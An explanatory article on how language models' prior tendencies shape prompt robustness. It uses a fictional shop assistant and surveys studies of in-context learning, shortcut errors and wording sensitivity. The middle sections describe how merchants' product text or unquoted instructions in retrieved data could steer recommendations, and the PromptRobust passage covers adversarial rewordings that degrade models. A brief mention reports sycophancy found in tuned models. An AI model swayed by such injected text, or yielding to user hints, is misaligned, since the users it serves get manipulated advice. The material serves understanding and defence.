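# How language models' prior tendencies affect prompt robustness and adversarial prompt manipulation

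## How a prompt becomes an answer in an application

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do many search engines, shopping sites and office tools. A model's prompt is the text it receives before it answers. Training leaves every model with leanings towards certain answers, brand names, list positions and opinions. These leanings, called prior tendencies or priors, exist before the prompt supplies any evidence.

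Priors affect prompt robustness, which is whether the output stays correct or consistent when somebody changes the prompt but not the task. They also affect adversarial prompt manipulation, in which somebody chooses or changes text in a prompt to make the output serve them instead of the user.

Suppose a customer tells the shopping assistant on an electronics shop's website, "I need a laptop for university, under 900 euros, with a battery that lasts all day." The shop stocks three laptops that might be suitable, the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar. (The laptops and the numbers about them are fictional.) A few seconds later, the assistant recommends one.

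### Tokens, scores and chance

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a guide for developers, equates a token with about four characters and 100 tokens with roughly 60 to 80 words. The customer's request is therefore about 25 tokens long.

From the whole sequence of tokens the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Suppose the assistant has already written "I recommend the", and that each laptop's name is a single token. The model might score the Alder at 2, the Birch at 1 and the Cedar at 0, with everything else so low that it hardly counts. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

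$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the application's developer can usually set. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, and a high one narrows them.

| Temperature | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The application then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. An early draw therefore affects the rest of the answer. Once "Alder" is in the text, the sentences that follow will most likely give reasons for buying an Alder. Many current models first write out reasoning that the user does not see. They produce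 that text token by token too, so they may already have chosen a laptop before the visible answer begins.

Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. With a setting called top-p, the software keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. At temperature 1, the Alder and the Birch together make up 91%, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes the Cedar, and no customer with this prompt will be told about it.

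At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, though Google Cloud describes the responses as only "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation left. The answer also doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. A model that gives the Alder a 51% probability produces the same answer as one that gives it 99%, although a slight change of wording could easily change the first model's answer and would probably not change the second's. At temperature 1, the assistant in the table would name something other than the Alder about one time in three with the same prompt, so two different answers to two wordings are, by themselves, weak evidence that the wording made a difference.

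### Where the leanings come from

The scores depend on the model's weights, the (usually) billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of that training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an algorithm corrects the weights after each batch of predictions. The model can learn to favor the Alder laptop without explicit instruction. If reviewers have written about the Alder for years and hardly mentioned the Birch, sentences about the best laptop for students will continue with "Alder" more often, and the weights will come to reflect that. Such learned preferences depend partly on merit and partly on how often people wrote about each option.

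A model that has only been pretrained would work poorly as a shop assistant, because it might follow a customer's request with a similar request from somebody else, as on a forum page. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. They usually add a stage in which the model learns from ratings of its answers. Together, these stages are often called "alignment tuning". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, explains that the models can continue any text but have been tuned on conversations in which they play only the assistant.

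Tuning adds its own tendencies, such as preferring a certain length and tone or going along with what the user suggests. Whether pretraining or tuning matters more seems to depend on the tendency. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) traced a set of human-like cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that giving way to hints in the prompt comes largely from alignment tuning, except in one model family.

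In an ordinary application, the weights then stay fixed. The prompt changes the model's output scores, but every customer uses the same model, as does every other business that builds on it. A lean towards the Alder will tend to show up for all of them until the provider replaces or retrains the model.

### What the model receives, and who wrote it

The customer typed one sentence, but the model receives a much longer prompt, and several people who have never met wrote parts of it.

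The prompt opens with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the business that runs the application (the operator). A laptop shop might tell its assistant to recommend only laptops in stock, to answer in under 100 words and not to discuss competitors' prices. OpenAI calls this part the developer message because it reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to follow even odd-looking operator instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Both companies say that users may not be able to see this text. For example, a shop could tell its assistant to mention the house brand first, and the customer would have no direct way of finding out.

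The shop's developers write a prompt template, which is fixed wording with slots that the application fills in for each customer. A simple template might read, "A customer asked [question]. These products match: [products]. Recommend one and explain why in two sentences." System prompts can have slots too. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude 4, which the programmer Simon Willison annotated, has a slot for the current date near the top.

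*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) examined 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, some of them by companies such as Uber and Microsoft. About half (50.9%) had a slot for material for the model to work on, such as a document or a piece of code, and 43.4% had slots for short settings such as a language or a user name. Only 24.5% had a slot for a question from the user, and 19.5% had one for background such as the chat history. The percentages are approximate, because a language model classified the slots and human checkers found it right on 81% of a small sample. But the ordering is plausible, since many applications use the model mainly to process text that nobody typed into a chat box.

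For the laptop question, the application fills the products slot by searching the shop's catalogue and pasting in the best matches, a technique known as retrieval. Three 150-word product descriptions come to between 560 and 750 tokens, compared with 25 for the customer's question. The shop may not have written any of these descriptions, because manufacturers and merchants commonly supply their own.

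OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation describes how this works for shopping inside ChatGPT. Approved merchants send OpenAI a file with the title, description, images, price and availability of each product. OpenAI recommends sending a full file once a day, with updates in between, so a merchant can change the wording of a description within hours. Merchants can add reviews and other optional details, which OpenAI says improve a product's ranking. OpenAI asks for concise, factual descriptions, and it may remove products or ban sellers that break its rules, such as those against deceptive practices. Within those limits, merchants write the text on which the model bases its recommendations, and they have the most to gain from being recommended.

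The last part concerns tools, which are programs that the model can request the application to run. The shop's assistant might have one that checks stock and another that estimates delivery times. The model receives only a description of each tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* sets out a format for this description, with a name, a plain-language account of what the tool does, and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model typically selects which tool to use, if any. The application then runs the selected tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

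Anthropic's software combines the tool descriptions and the developer's own instructions into one system prompt. If the shop gets its delivery tool from an outside supplier, the supplier's description of the tool appears alongside the shop's own rules in the system prompt, the part of the prompt the model has learned to give the most weight.

| Part of the prompt | Usual author | Who else could change it |
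|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop, as operator | A contractor who maintains the assistant; the model's provider, which can add instructions |
| Template | The shop's developers | The maintainers of any shared template or library they use |
| User question | The customer | The author of any text or ready-made prompt that the customer pastes in |
| Retrieved product descriptions | Manufacturers and merchants | Staff who edit the catalogue; reviewers, if the catalogue includes reviews |
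| Tool descriptions | The developer of each tool | An outside supplier who updates the tool |

Model providers try to make their models distinguish between these sources. Under the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's, and instructions in tool results and quoted text have no authority. (This is the October 2025 version. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list for an August 2026 update concern other subjects.) Anthropic also wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool results as information, not commands.

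This protection is incomplete, however. The model receives all the parts as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message begins, and it follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. The protection also depends on how the developer assembles the prompt. The *Model Spec* allows developers to put data into the user's message, and it treats unquoted instructions there as coming from the user. If a developer pastes product descriptions into that message without quotation marks, then, on a literal reading, any instructions the merchants wrote in them have the same authority as the customer's own.

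More fundamentally, a ranking of instructions only determines whose instructions count. The model should take into account a product description that gives no instructions but presents the Birch in the most flattering terms available. The ranking doesn't determine how much that description should affect the recommendation, because that is a question about evidence.

### Adding up leanings and evidence

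Probabilities are an awkward unit for this, because they bunch up near 0% and 100%. Researchers often use log-odds instead. Suppose the choice is between the Alder and the Birch, and the model names the Alder with probability $p$. The odds of the Alder are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

An even chance has log-odds of 0. Positive numbers favour the Alder and negative ones the Birch.

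Say that the model would name the Alder 80% of the time if it knew only that a student wanted a laptop. The odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. Now the application adds the customer's wish for all-day battery life and the two product descriptions, which give the Birch 16 hours and the Alder 7. Suppose this evidence is worth 2 points of log-odds in the Birch's favour. Then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, which converts back to a 35% chance of the Alder. The same evidence has quite different results if the model starts from somewhere else:

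| Chance of the Alder before the evidence | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance of the Alder after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −2.00 | 12% |
| 80% | 1.39 | −0.61 | 35% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.94 | 72% |

In the last row, the assistant still recommends the seven-hour laptop nearly three-quarters of the time, even though the user asked for a battery that lasts all day. At temperature 0, it would recommend that laptop almost every time.

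This addition is exact for an ideal reasoner who updates by the rules of probability. A language model may not combine its leanings and its evidence this way, and the 2 points are an assumption. Log-odds are still a good measure, because some shifts are hard to see in percentages. A one-point shift towards the Alder raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

At temperature 1, the log-odds between two tokens are also the difference between the model's raw scores for them, so the Alder's 2 and the Birch's 1 in the earlier example give log-odds of 1. Some services let developers read or change these values. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, can return the logarithm of each output token's probability. It also accepts a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that it adds to a chosen token's score before sampling. A bias of 1 on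 the Birch would make the two laptops equally likely, while the extreme values should ban a token or force it.

A shop that has measured its assistant's lean towards the Alder could try to subtract it, or rewrite the template to reduce its effect. The Alder's manufacturer can query the same model, so it could also measure the lean and write a product description that exploits it. Knowing a model's priors might therefore help make its answers steadier, but it might also help someone else steer them.

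## What a prior tendency is and how it is measured

Measuring a prior tendency requires a prompt that states the task but gives no reason to prefer any answer. When there are two possible answers, the prior is the model's log-odds between them given that prompt. For the shop's assistant, the prompt might be a request to recommend a laptop for a student, with the Alder and the Birch listed by name only.

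Even that prompt isn't neutral, because it has to list one laptop first. Suppose the model picks the Alder 80% of the time when the Alder is listed first and 60% of the time when it is listed second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. If the effects of the laptop and its position add in log-odds, the average of the two values, 0.90, is the lean towards the Alder, and half their difference, 0.49, is the lean towards whichever laptop is listed first. Someone who ran only the first prompt would attribute the full 1.39 to the laptop.

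A prior is different from factual knowledge. A model knows a fact, in the ordinary sense, if it answers correctly when asked directly. It may know that the Birch's battery lasts 16 hours and still name the Alder when a customer asks for a long battery life. A prior can also lead to good answers. If the Alder suits most students, leaning towards it works well except for customers with unusual needs.

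Social bias is a prior about groups of people, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. Priors can also be unrelated to social groups. For example, a model may prefer whichever answer is labeled A.

Prompt sensitivity measures how much the output changes when the same task is worded differently. A strong prior can make this sensitivity very low even when the output is wrong. For example, a model with a 99% lean towards the Alder will recommend it under almost any wording, even to a customer who needs a long battery life, for whom it is the wrong choice.

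Finally, results vary randomly between runs of the same prompt. If the true probability of the Alder is 66.5%, a set of 100 runs will produce between about 57 and 76 Alders 95% of the time. A tester therefore needs many runs, or the token probabilities, to distinguish a gap of a few percentage points from chance.

Leanings exist at several levels, from single symbols to the model's idea of what the user wants:

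| What the model leans towards | Example | A change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer labels | Choosing "A" or "yes" more often than the content justifies | Swap the labels, or send a question with no content |
| List positions | Choosing the first product in a list | Shuffle the list |
| Familiar names | Recommending a famous brand over an unknown one with the same specifications | Keep the description and change the name |
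| Word associations | Linking a short distance with walking | Remove or replace the word |
| Guesses about the task | Summarising a review that the shop wanted the model to classify | Add examples, or state the task differently |

One prompt can trigger several of these at once, as the list of two laptops did. The best-developed theory of priors started from the last row of the table.

### Inferring the task from examples

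Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contained no instruction to name nationalities.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model is working out which kind of document it is in. They called each kind a concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has learned to predict many kinds of document has to identify the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a list of examples. For a finite set of concepts, the account is:

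$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concepts}}p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

The model's prediction is an average of each concept's prediction, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to the concept's prior probability (how common it was in training) multiplied by the probability it gives the prompt.

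The prior enters this product once, while every new example multiplies the evidence. Suppose a wrong concept was 20 times as common in training as the right one, and each example fits the right concept twice as well. After four examples, the evidence favors the right concept by 16 to 1, but the wrong concept is still more probable. The fifth example raises the ratio to 32 to 1, which makes the right concept more probable.

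Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, and that the training text comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. The right concept must be among those in the training text, and all of its transitions must have some minimum probability. The proof's main condition concerns the joins between examples. Ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join is misleading evidence. In-context learning works if, for every wrong concept $\theta$,

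$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average log-odds that the $k$ tokens of one example contribute in favour of the right concept $\theta^*$. The right side contains bounds on the errors from the unusual start of each example and the separator before it. Longer examples therefore help, even when the extra tokens are in the question rather than the answer.

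To test the theory, they trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training text contained only one concept, or when the test used concepts absent from training. Bayes' rule predicts the second failure, since no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. But reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, so even in this simple setting the examples did not act as interchangeable pieces of evidence.

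Real training text is much messier than this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applied the same idea to large practical models, again treating the output as inference over hidden concepts. Both works leave open how often a model will infer a common concept when the prompt supports a rare one.

### When a frequent association outweighs the prompt

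When asked whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to have their car washed, many models have recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. One of the sample answers in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) described the question as "trickier than it sounds" but still recommended walking unless the user had trouble getting around.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used this question to motivate an extension of the Bayesian account. In their model, a prompt $z$ activates "keys", which are noticeable features such as "50 metres" or "car wash". Each key $k$ brings up a task $t$, such as choosing a convenient way to travel or making sure that the car gets washed. The probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted average over these pairs:

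$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

Their main theorem compares a shortcut answer (here, walk) with the correct answer (drive). It rests on three assumptions:

1. Only two pairs matter, one for the shortcut and one for the correct answer.
2. The prompt does not shift the balance between them.
3. Each pair leads to its own answer, and the shortcut pair is at least as confident in its answer as the correct pair is.

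Write $\pi$ for how common each answer's pair was in the training text, and $c$ for the probability that the pair gives to its own answer. For the car wash, the theorem then states that

$$\frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})}\gtrsim\frac{\pi_{\text{walk}}}{\pi_{\text{drive}}}\times\frac{c_{\text{walk}}}{c_{\text{drive}}}\gtrsim 1$$

So the shortcut answer wins if its pair was sufficiently more common in training. This result is approximate because the proof drops a constant factor. It also depends mostly on the second assumption, that the prompt can't change the odds between the two pairs. Under that assumption, the odds stay as they were after training, so the more common pair wins almost by definition.

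Ordinary Bayesian updating also counts the evidence in the prompt. Adding log-odds, as in the laptop example, is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose training has left the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of walking, and the words "car wash" are 5 to 1 evidence in favour of driving. The final odds are 20 × 1/5, or 4 to 1 for walking, so the model gives the wrong answer 80% of the time. With evidence of 40 to 1, the final odds are 20 × 1/40, or 2 to 1 for driving, so the model is right 67% of the time. Under the theorem's second assumption, the odds would be 20 to 1 for walking in both cases.

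Hu and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix, where they let the prompt multiply or divide the weight of any pair by up to $B$. The prompt can raise one pair and lower the other, so it can shift the odds between them by up to $B^2$. If the shortcut's head start is larger than $B^2$, the shortcut is certain to keep the greater weight. For example, a shortcut with a head start of 20 to 1 keeps the greater weight under any prompt if prompts can shift the odds by at most a factor of 5. If prompts can shift the odds by a factor of 40, the outcome depends on the prompt.

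Experiments on the car wash question suggest that this weaker version is much closer to the truth. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash at many distances, with a coffee shop as the comparison. Changing the destination to a car wash lowered the log-odds of walking by between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model, which is equivalent to evidence of between about 7 to 1 and 24,000 to 1 in favour of driving. The prompt therefore shifts the odds, and the theorem's second assumption is false for this question.

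Yet with the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models still preferred walking in all six phrasings. They switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A person who had understood the problem would say "drive" at any distance. The models behaved as if they were adding a preference for walking that faded with distance to a roughly constant push towards driving. The Alder's 95% head start and the two points of battery evidence against it add up in the same way.

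The wording around the question can also change the result. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran six versions of the prompt 20 times each on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The question alone never produced the right answer. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy to 30%, and telling the model to write out the situation, task, action and result in turn raised it to 85%. Jo attributes the improvement to the model having to state the goal before it reached a conclusion. The study covers only one question and one model, but an increase from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20 is too large to be explained by chance.

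Hu and colleagues expect their assumption to hold mainly when the two keys rarely appeared together in training. A model trained on many discussions of short trips to car washes can learn which key matters there. If so, training on this now well-known puzzle would probably correct the model's answer to it but might not correct similar mistakes.

### Facts that a model can recall but does not use

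A model may give a wrong answer because a prior overrode what it knew or because it didn't know the right answer. You can't tell which from the wrong answer alone, so Hu and colleagues built a set of test questions, TrapQA, to separate the two cases.

Its larger part has 2,925 questions about scientists, drawn from profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. Names were removed from the profiles, and the most similar pairs were kept. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. One question describes a prominent theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

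In separate conversations, the model answered two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. In this case, the questions would be whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. A model that answers both correctly has the facts it needs to choose between the two scientists. None of the models could search the web.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate when both facts were known | Share of errors with both facts known |
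|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
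| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

The ranking of the models is less reliable than the pattern within each row, particularly for Gemini, which was used to help write the questions. In six of the eight settings, the model had learned both facts in more than half of the cases it got wrong.

Lucky guesses on the yes-or-no questions can't explain much of this. The correct answer is always yes to one question and no to the other, so a model that guessed would get both wrong about as often as both right. Claude with low thinking got both facts right in 424 of its 699 errors and both wrong in only 9.

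When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models can therefore compare two people when given the facts, but they often fail to recall the deciding fact when they need it. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT slightly, and Gemini not at all.

It is less clear that a prior causes these failures. Each question has only two options, so an error looks the same whether a strong association led the model to the wrong answer or the model failed to retrieve the fact and guessed. The simplest prior to suspect is a preference for famous names, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Claude with low thinking erred in 17.40% of those cases and 34.19% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between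 a particular person and a particular award, employer or field. That may be right, but they could not inspect the models' training text to count such links, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

TrapQA's other 500 questions concern everyday choices, and they bear more directly on priors because the deciding information is in the prompt. To find tempting wrong answers, the researchers started from a large collection of people's word associations. In one question, the user needs to tell a lighting operator where a spare cable is while the operator is running cues in a live performance. The correct choice is to send a headset message, but a model chose to tap the operator on the shoulder and speak. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model 36.4%. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models answered incorrectly.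 The researchers designed every question as a trap, so these rates don't indicate how often the models fail on ordinary requests.

### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

Choices between two answers give one number for a lean. Some priors cover a whole range of values, such as how long a man will live. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method from psychology to recover such a prior from GPT-4. For lifespans it works as follows:

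1. Tell the model that a man is 40, say, and ask what age he will reach.
2. If the model answers 78, pick an age at random between 1 and 78, for example 23.
3. Ask the same question about a man of 23.
4. Keep going, using only the latest answer to pick the next age.

Each age gives a little information about the lifespan, since a man of 60 can't die at 50. But the random draw discards most of that information, so the model has to rely on its own expectations to supply the rest in every round. After enough rounds, the starting age should no longer matter, and the answers should reflect only those expectations.

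The mathematical argument is short. Call the lifespan $h$ and the age $d$. Suppose that the answers in one round already follow the model's prior $p(h)$. The next age then comes from $p(d\mid h)$, and a Bayesian model draws its next answer $h'$ from $p(h'\mid d)$. The new answers have the distribution

$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h')$$

which is the prior again. Another round leaves the prior unchanged, and under fairly mild conditions the chain approaches it from any starting point. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

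Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question, at temperature 1. For six everyday quantities, including film takings, the length of poems and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched those of people who had gone through the same procedure. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of the pharaohs, which people overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths also used the recovered priors to predict GPT-4's judgments about cause and effect in new cases. These predictions correlated slightly better with its judgments than those of a model that assumed all causal strengths were equally likely. The correlations were 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect, and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

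In a coin-flip experiment, GPT-4 saw how many of 10 flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in another 100. That prediction set the chance of heads for the next 10 flips, and repeating these steps formed a chain. Most chains ended close to all heads or all tails. Taken literally, this result means GPT-4 expected nearly every coin to be completely biased. Human chains also end up at the extremes, which Zhu and Griffiths took as a sign that GPT-4 and people share a prior.

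Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation. A model with no expectations about coins would scale up the share of heads it sees, so after 7 heads in 10 flips it would predict 70 in 100. The next 10 flips, drawn at that rate, might give 8 heads, and the model would then predict 80. The share of heads drifts this way until a round gives 0 or 10 heads, after which it can't change. The result looks like a belief that coins are heavily biased, but it comes from the procedure. It also happens quickly. The share of heads times the share of tails, which is largest for an even split and zero at the extremes, shrinks by a tenth each round on average, so only 28% of it is left after 12 rounds.

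Where this kind of chain ends depends on where it starts. The average number of heads stays constant from round to round, so a chain that starts at 7 heads out of 10 ends at all heads 70% of the time, and one that starts at 2 does so 20% of the time. With true Gibbs sampling, the final distribution doesn't depend on the starting point, so Cui and Yu varied the starting point and checked whether the final distribution changed.

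On coin flips, GPT-4o mini's did, and it closely followed the predicted percentages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended up in the same place from every start, with the two Claude models centred on fair coins. GPT-4o also passed this test, but only because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave that end and always finished at all heads. Passing is therefore necessary for a trustworthy result but not sufficient. On life expectancy, every model tested passed.

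Cui and Yu did not run the original GPT-4, so its coin result might still reflect a real prior. The lifespan results look safer. Anyone using the method would need to repeat the check for each model and question, and confirm that the chain is long enough. Researchers still do not routinely check chain length. For example, *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026), which uses related chains to draw consistent samples from language models, set the number of discarded early rounds by rule of thumb instead of a formal test.

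### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

The chain method works only if the model updates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo does this in medical prediction. They asked it to predict outcomes for invented patients as a linear model would, by weighting each measurement and adding up the results. They then inferred from its predictions which weights it appeared to be using. They repeated this many times, with 100 wordings of the task, and used the resulting distribution of weights as the model's prior.

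Next they put real patient records into the prompt, extracted the weights again, and compared them with the weights Bayes' rule gives for the same prior and records. This comparison was meaningful for only two of the five datasets, those where the model's predictions stayed linear. The two distributions of weights roughly agreed on diabetes but not on heart disease.

That is weak support for the Bayesian account, though GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model. Part of the problem may also have been arithmetic, because the model predicted poorly even on an artificial task where the prompt gave it the exact equation.

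AutoElicit's main purpose is to have a language model state its priors, as a best guess and a margin of error for each weight, so that doctors can use them in simple statistical models. The stated priors worked well in those models, but they differed from the priors implied by the language model's own predictions by 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Asking a model about its tendencies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its behavior.

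A different test requires no estimate of the prior. If a model's probabilities express a settled belief, its own answers give it no new information, so reading them back shouldn't move its probabilities in any predictable direction. This is called the martingale property. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, note that earlier researchers had found violations on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. For a test closer to normal use, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Starting the prompt with five independently generated answers from the model removed most of the drift.

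A steady average is necessary for a coherent belief but does not prove one. The early drift also matters for measurement, because most applications use a model's first answer, and a lean measured after ten answers could differ from the lean in the first. A shop that wants to know how strongly its assistant favours the Alder should measure the first recommendation, using its own template with the laptops listed in every order, and repeat this whenever the template or the model changes.

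## How much wording alone changes a model's answers

The electronics shop's template ends with "Recommend one and explain why in two sentences." A developer might change this to "Choose the best match and give your reasons in two sentences" and expect the same recommendations. The measured effects of such changes range from almost none to a 76-point difference in accuracy. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers allowed different changes and graded the answers differently.

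### What it means to be robust

Robustness is relative to a task, a set of allowed changes to the prompt and a measure. The shop's task might be to name the laptop in stock that best suits each customer. The allowed changes might include synonyms, different layouts and typos that leave the request readable. They wouldn't include deleting the customer's budget, which could change the right answer, or replacing the template with text unrelated to the task.

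For the measure, suppose a tester tries $n$ prompts and finds an accuracy of $A(p_i)$ with prompt $p_i$. The simplest summary is the spread between the best prompt and the worst:

$$\text{spread}=\max_i A(p_i)-\min_i A(p_i)$$

Adding more prompts can only widen the spread, so a spread from 10 prompts is not comparable with one from 300. The standard deviation uses every prompt, not just the two extremes:

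$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A(p_i)-\bar{A}\right)^2}$$

Developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to rank models against each other. To see whether a new wording changes the ranking of $K$ models, researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, where $d_k$ is the number of places that model $k$ moves:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

An unchanged ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8.

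All of these start from average accuracy. Per-question consistency looks at single answers instead. If $N_i$ prompts ask question $i$, and $n_i(y)$ of them produce answer $y$, then

$$C_i=\frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

This needs no answer key, so it also works for opinions. It can also reveal changes that the averages hide, as in this invented test of three templates on four customers:

| Customer | Right laptop | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Consistency |
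|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Alder | Alder | Alder | 1.00 |
| 2 | Birch | Birch | Alder | Birch | 0.67 |
| 3 | Cedar | Cedar | Cedar | Alder | 0.67 |
| 4 | Birch | Alder | Birch | Birch | 0.67 |

Every template is right for three of the four customers, so the spread and standard deviation of accuracy are both zero. Yet for three of the four customers, the recommendation depends on which template is used. High consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since an assistant that always recommended the Alder would score 1 on consistency.

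### Early findings of extreme sensitivity

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied changes that hardly any reader would notice. Their program, FormatSpread, keeps the instruction and the worked examples fixed and varies only the layout, such as the capitals in a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields, or the numbering of a list. Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of compute, so the program tests layouts on small batches of questions. It uses half of these tests to look for the best layout and half for the worst.

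Llama 2 and Falcon models were tested on 53 tasks, with ten random prompt layouts for each. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Gaps remained with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Part of a typical spread of this size may come from answers that flip at random rather than from one layout being better. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, the best and worst of ten such tests would differ by about 5 points. But chance can't explain a spread of 76 points, and it doesn't explain the changes in ranking either. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points with one layout, another layout gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. In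 about three-quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, searched for wordings that made models fail. Their algorithms altered a prompt and tested it on a dataset, which took about 100 passes through the data per prompt. This produced 4,788 altered prompts covering 13 datasets. Replacing words with near-synonyms reduced performance by 31% to 33% on average, adding typing errors by 17% to 21%, and adding irrelevant text at the end by 11% to 12%. (The paper's summary gives 39% for word replacements, which doesn't match its table.) These are relative reductions, so a 33% drop lowers an accuracy of 80% to about 54%.

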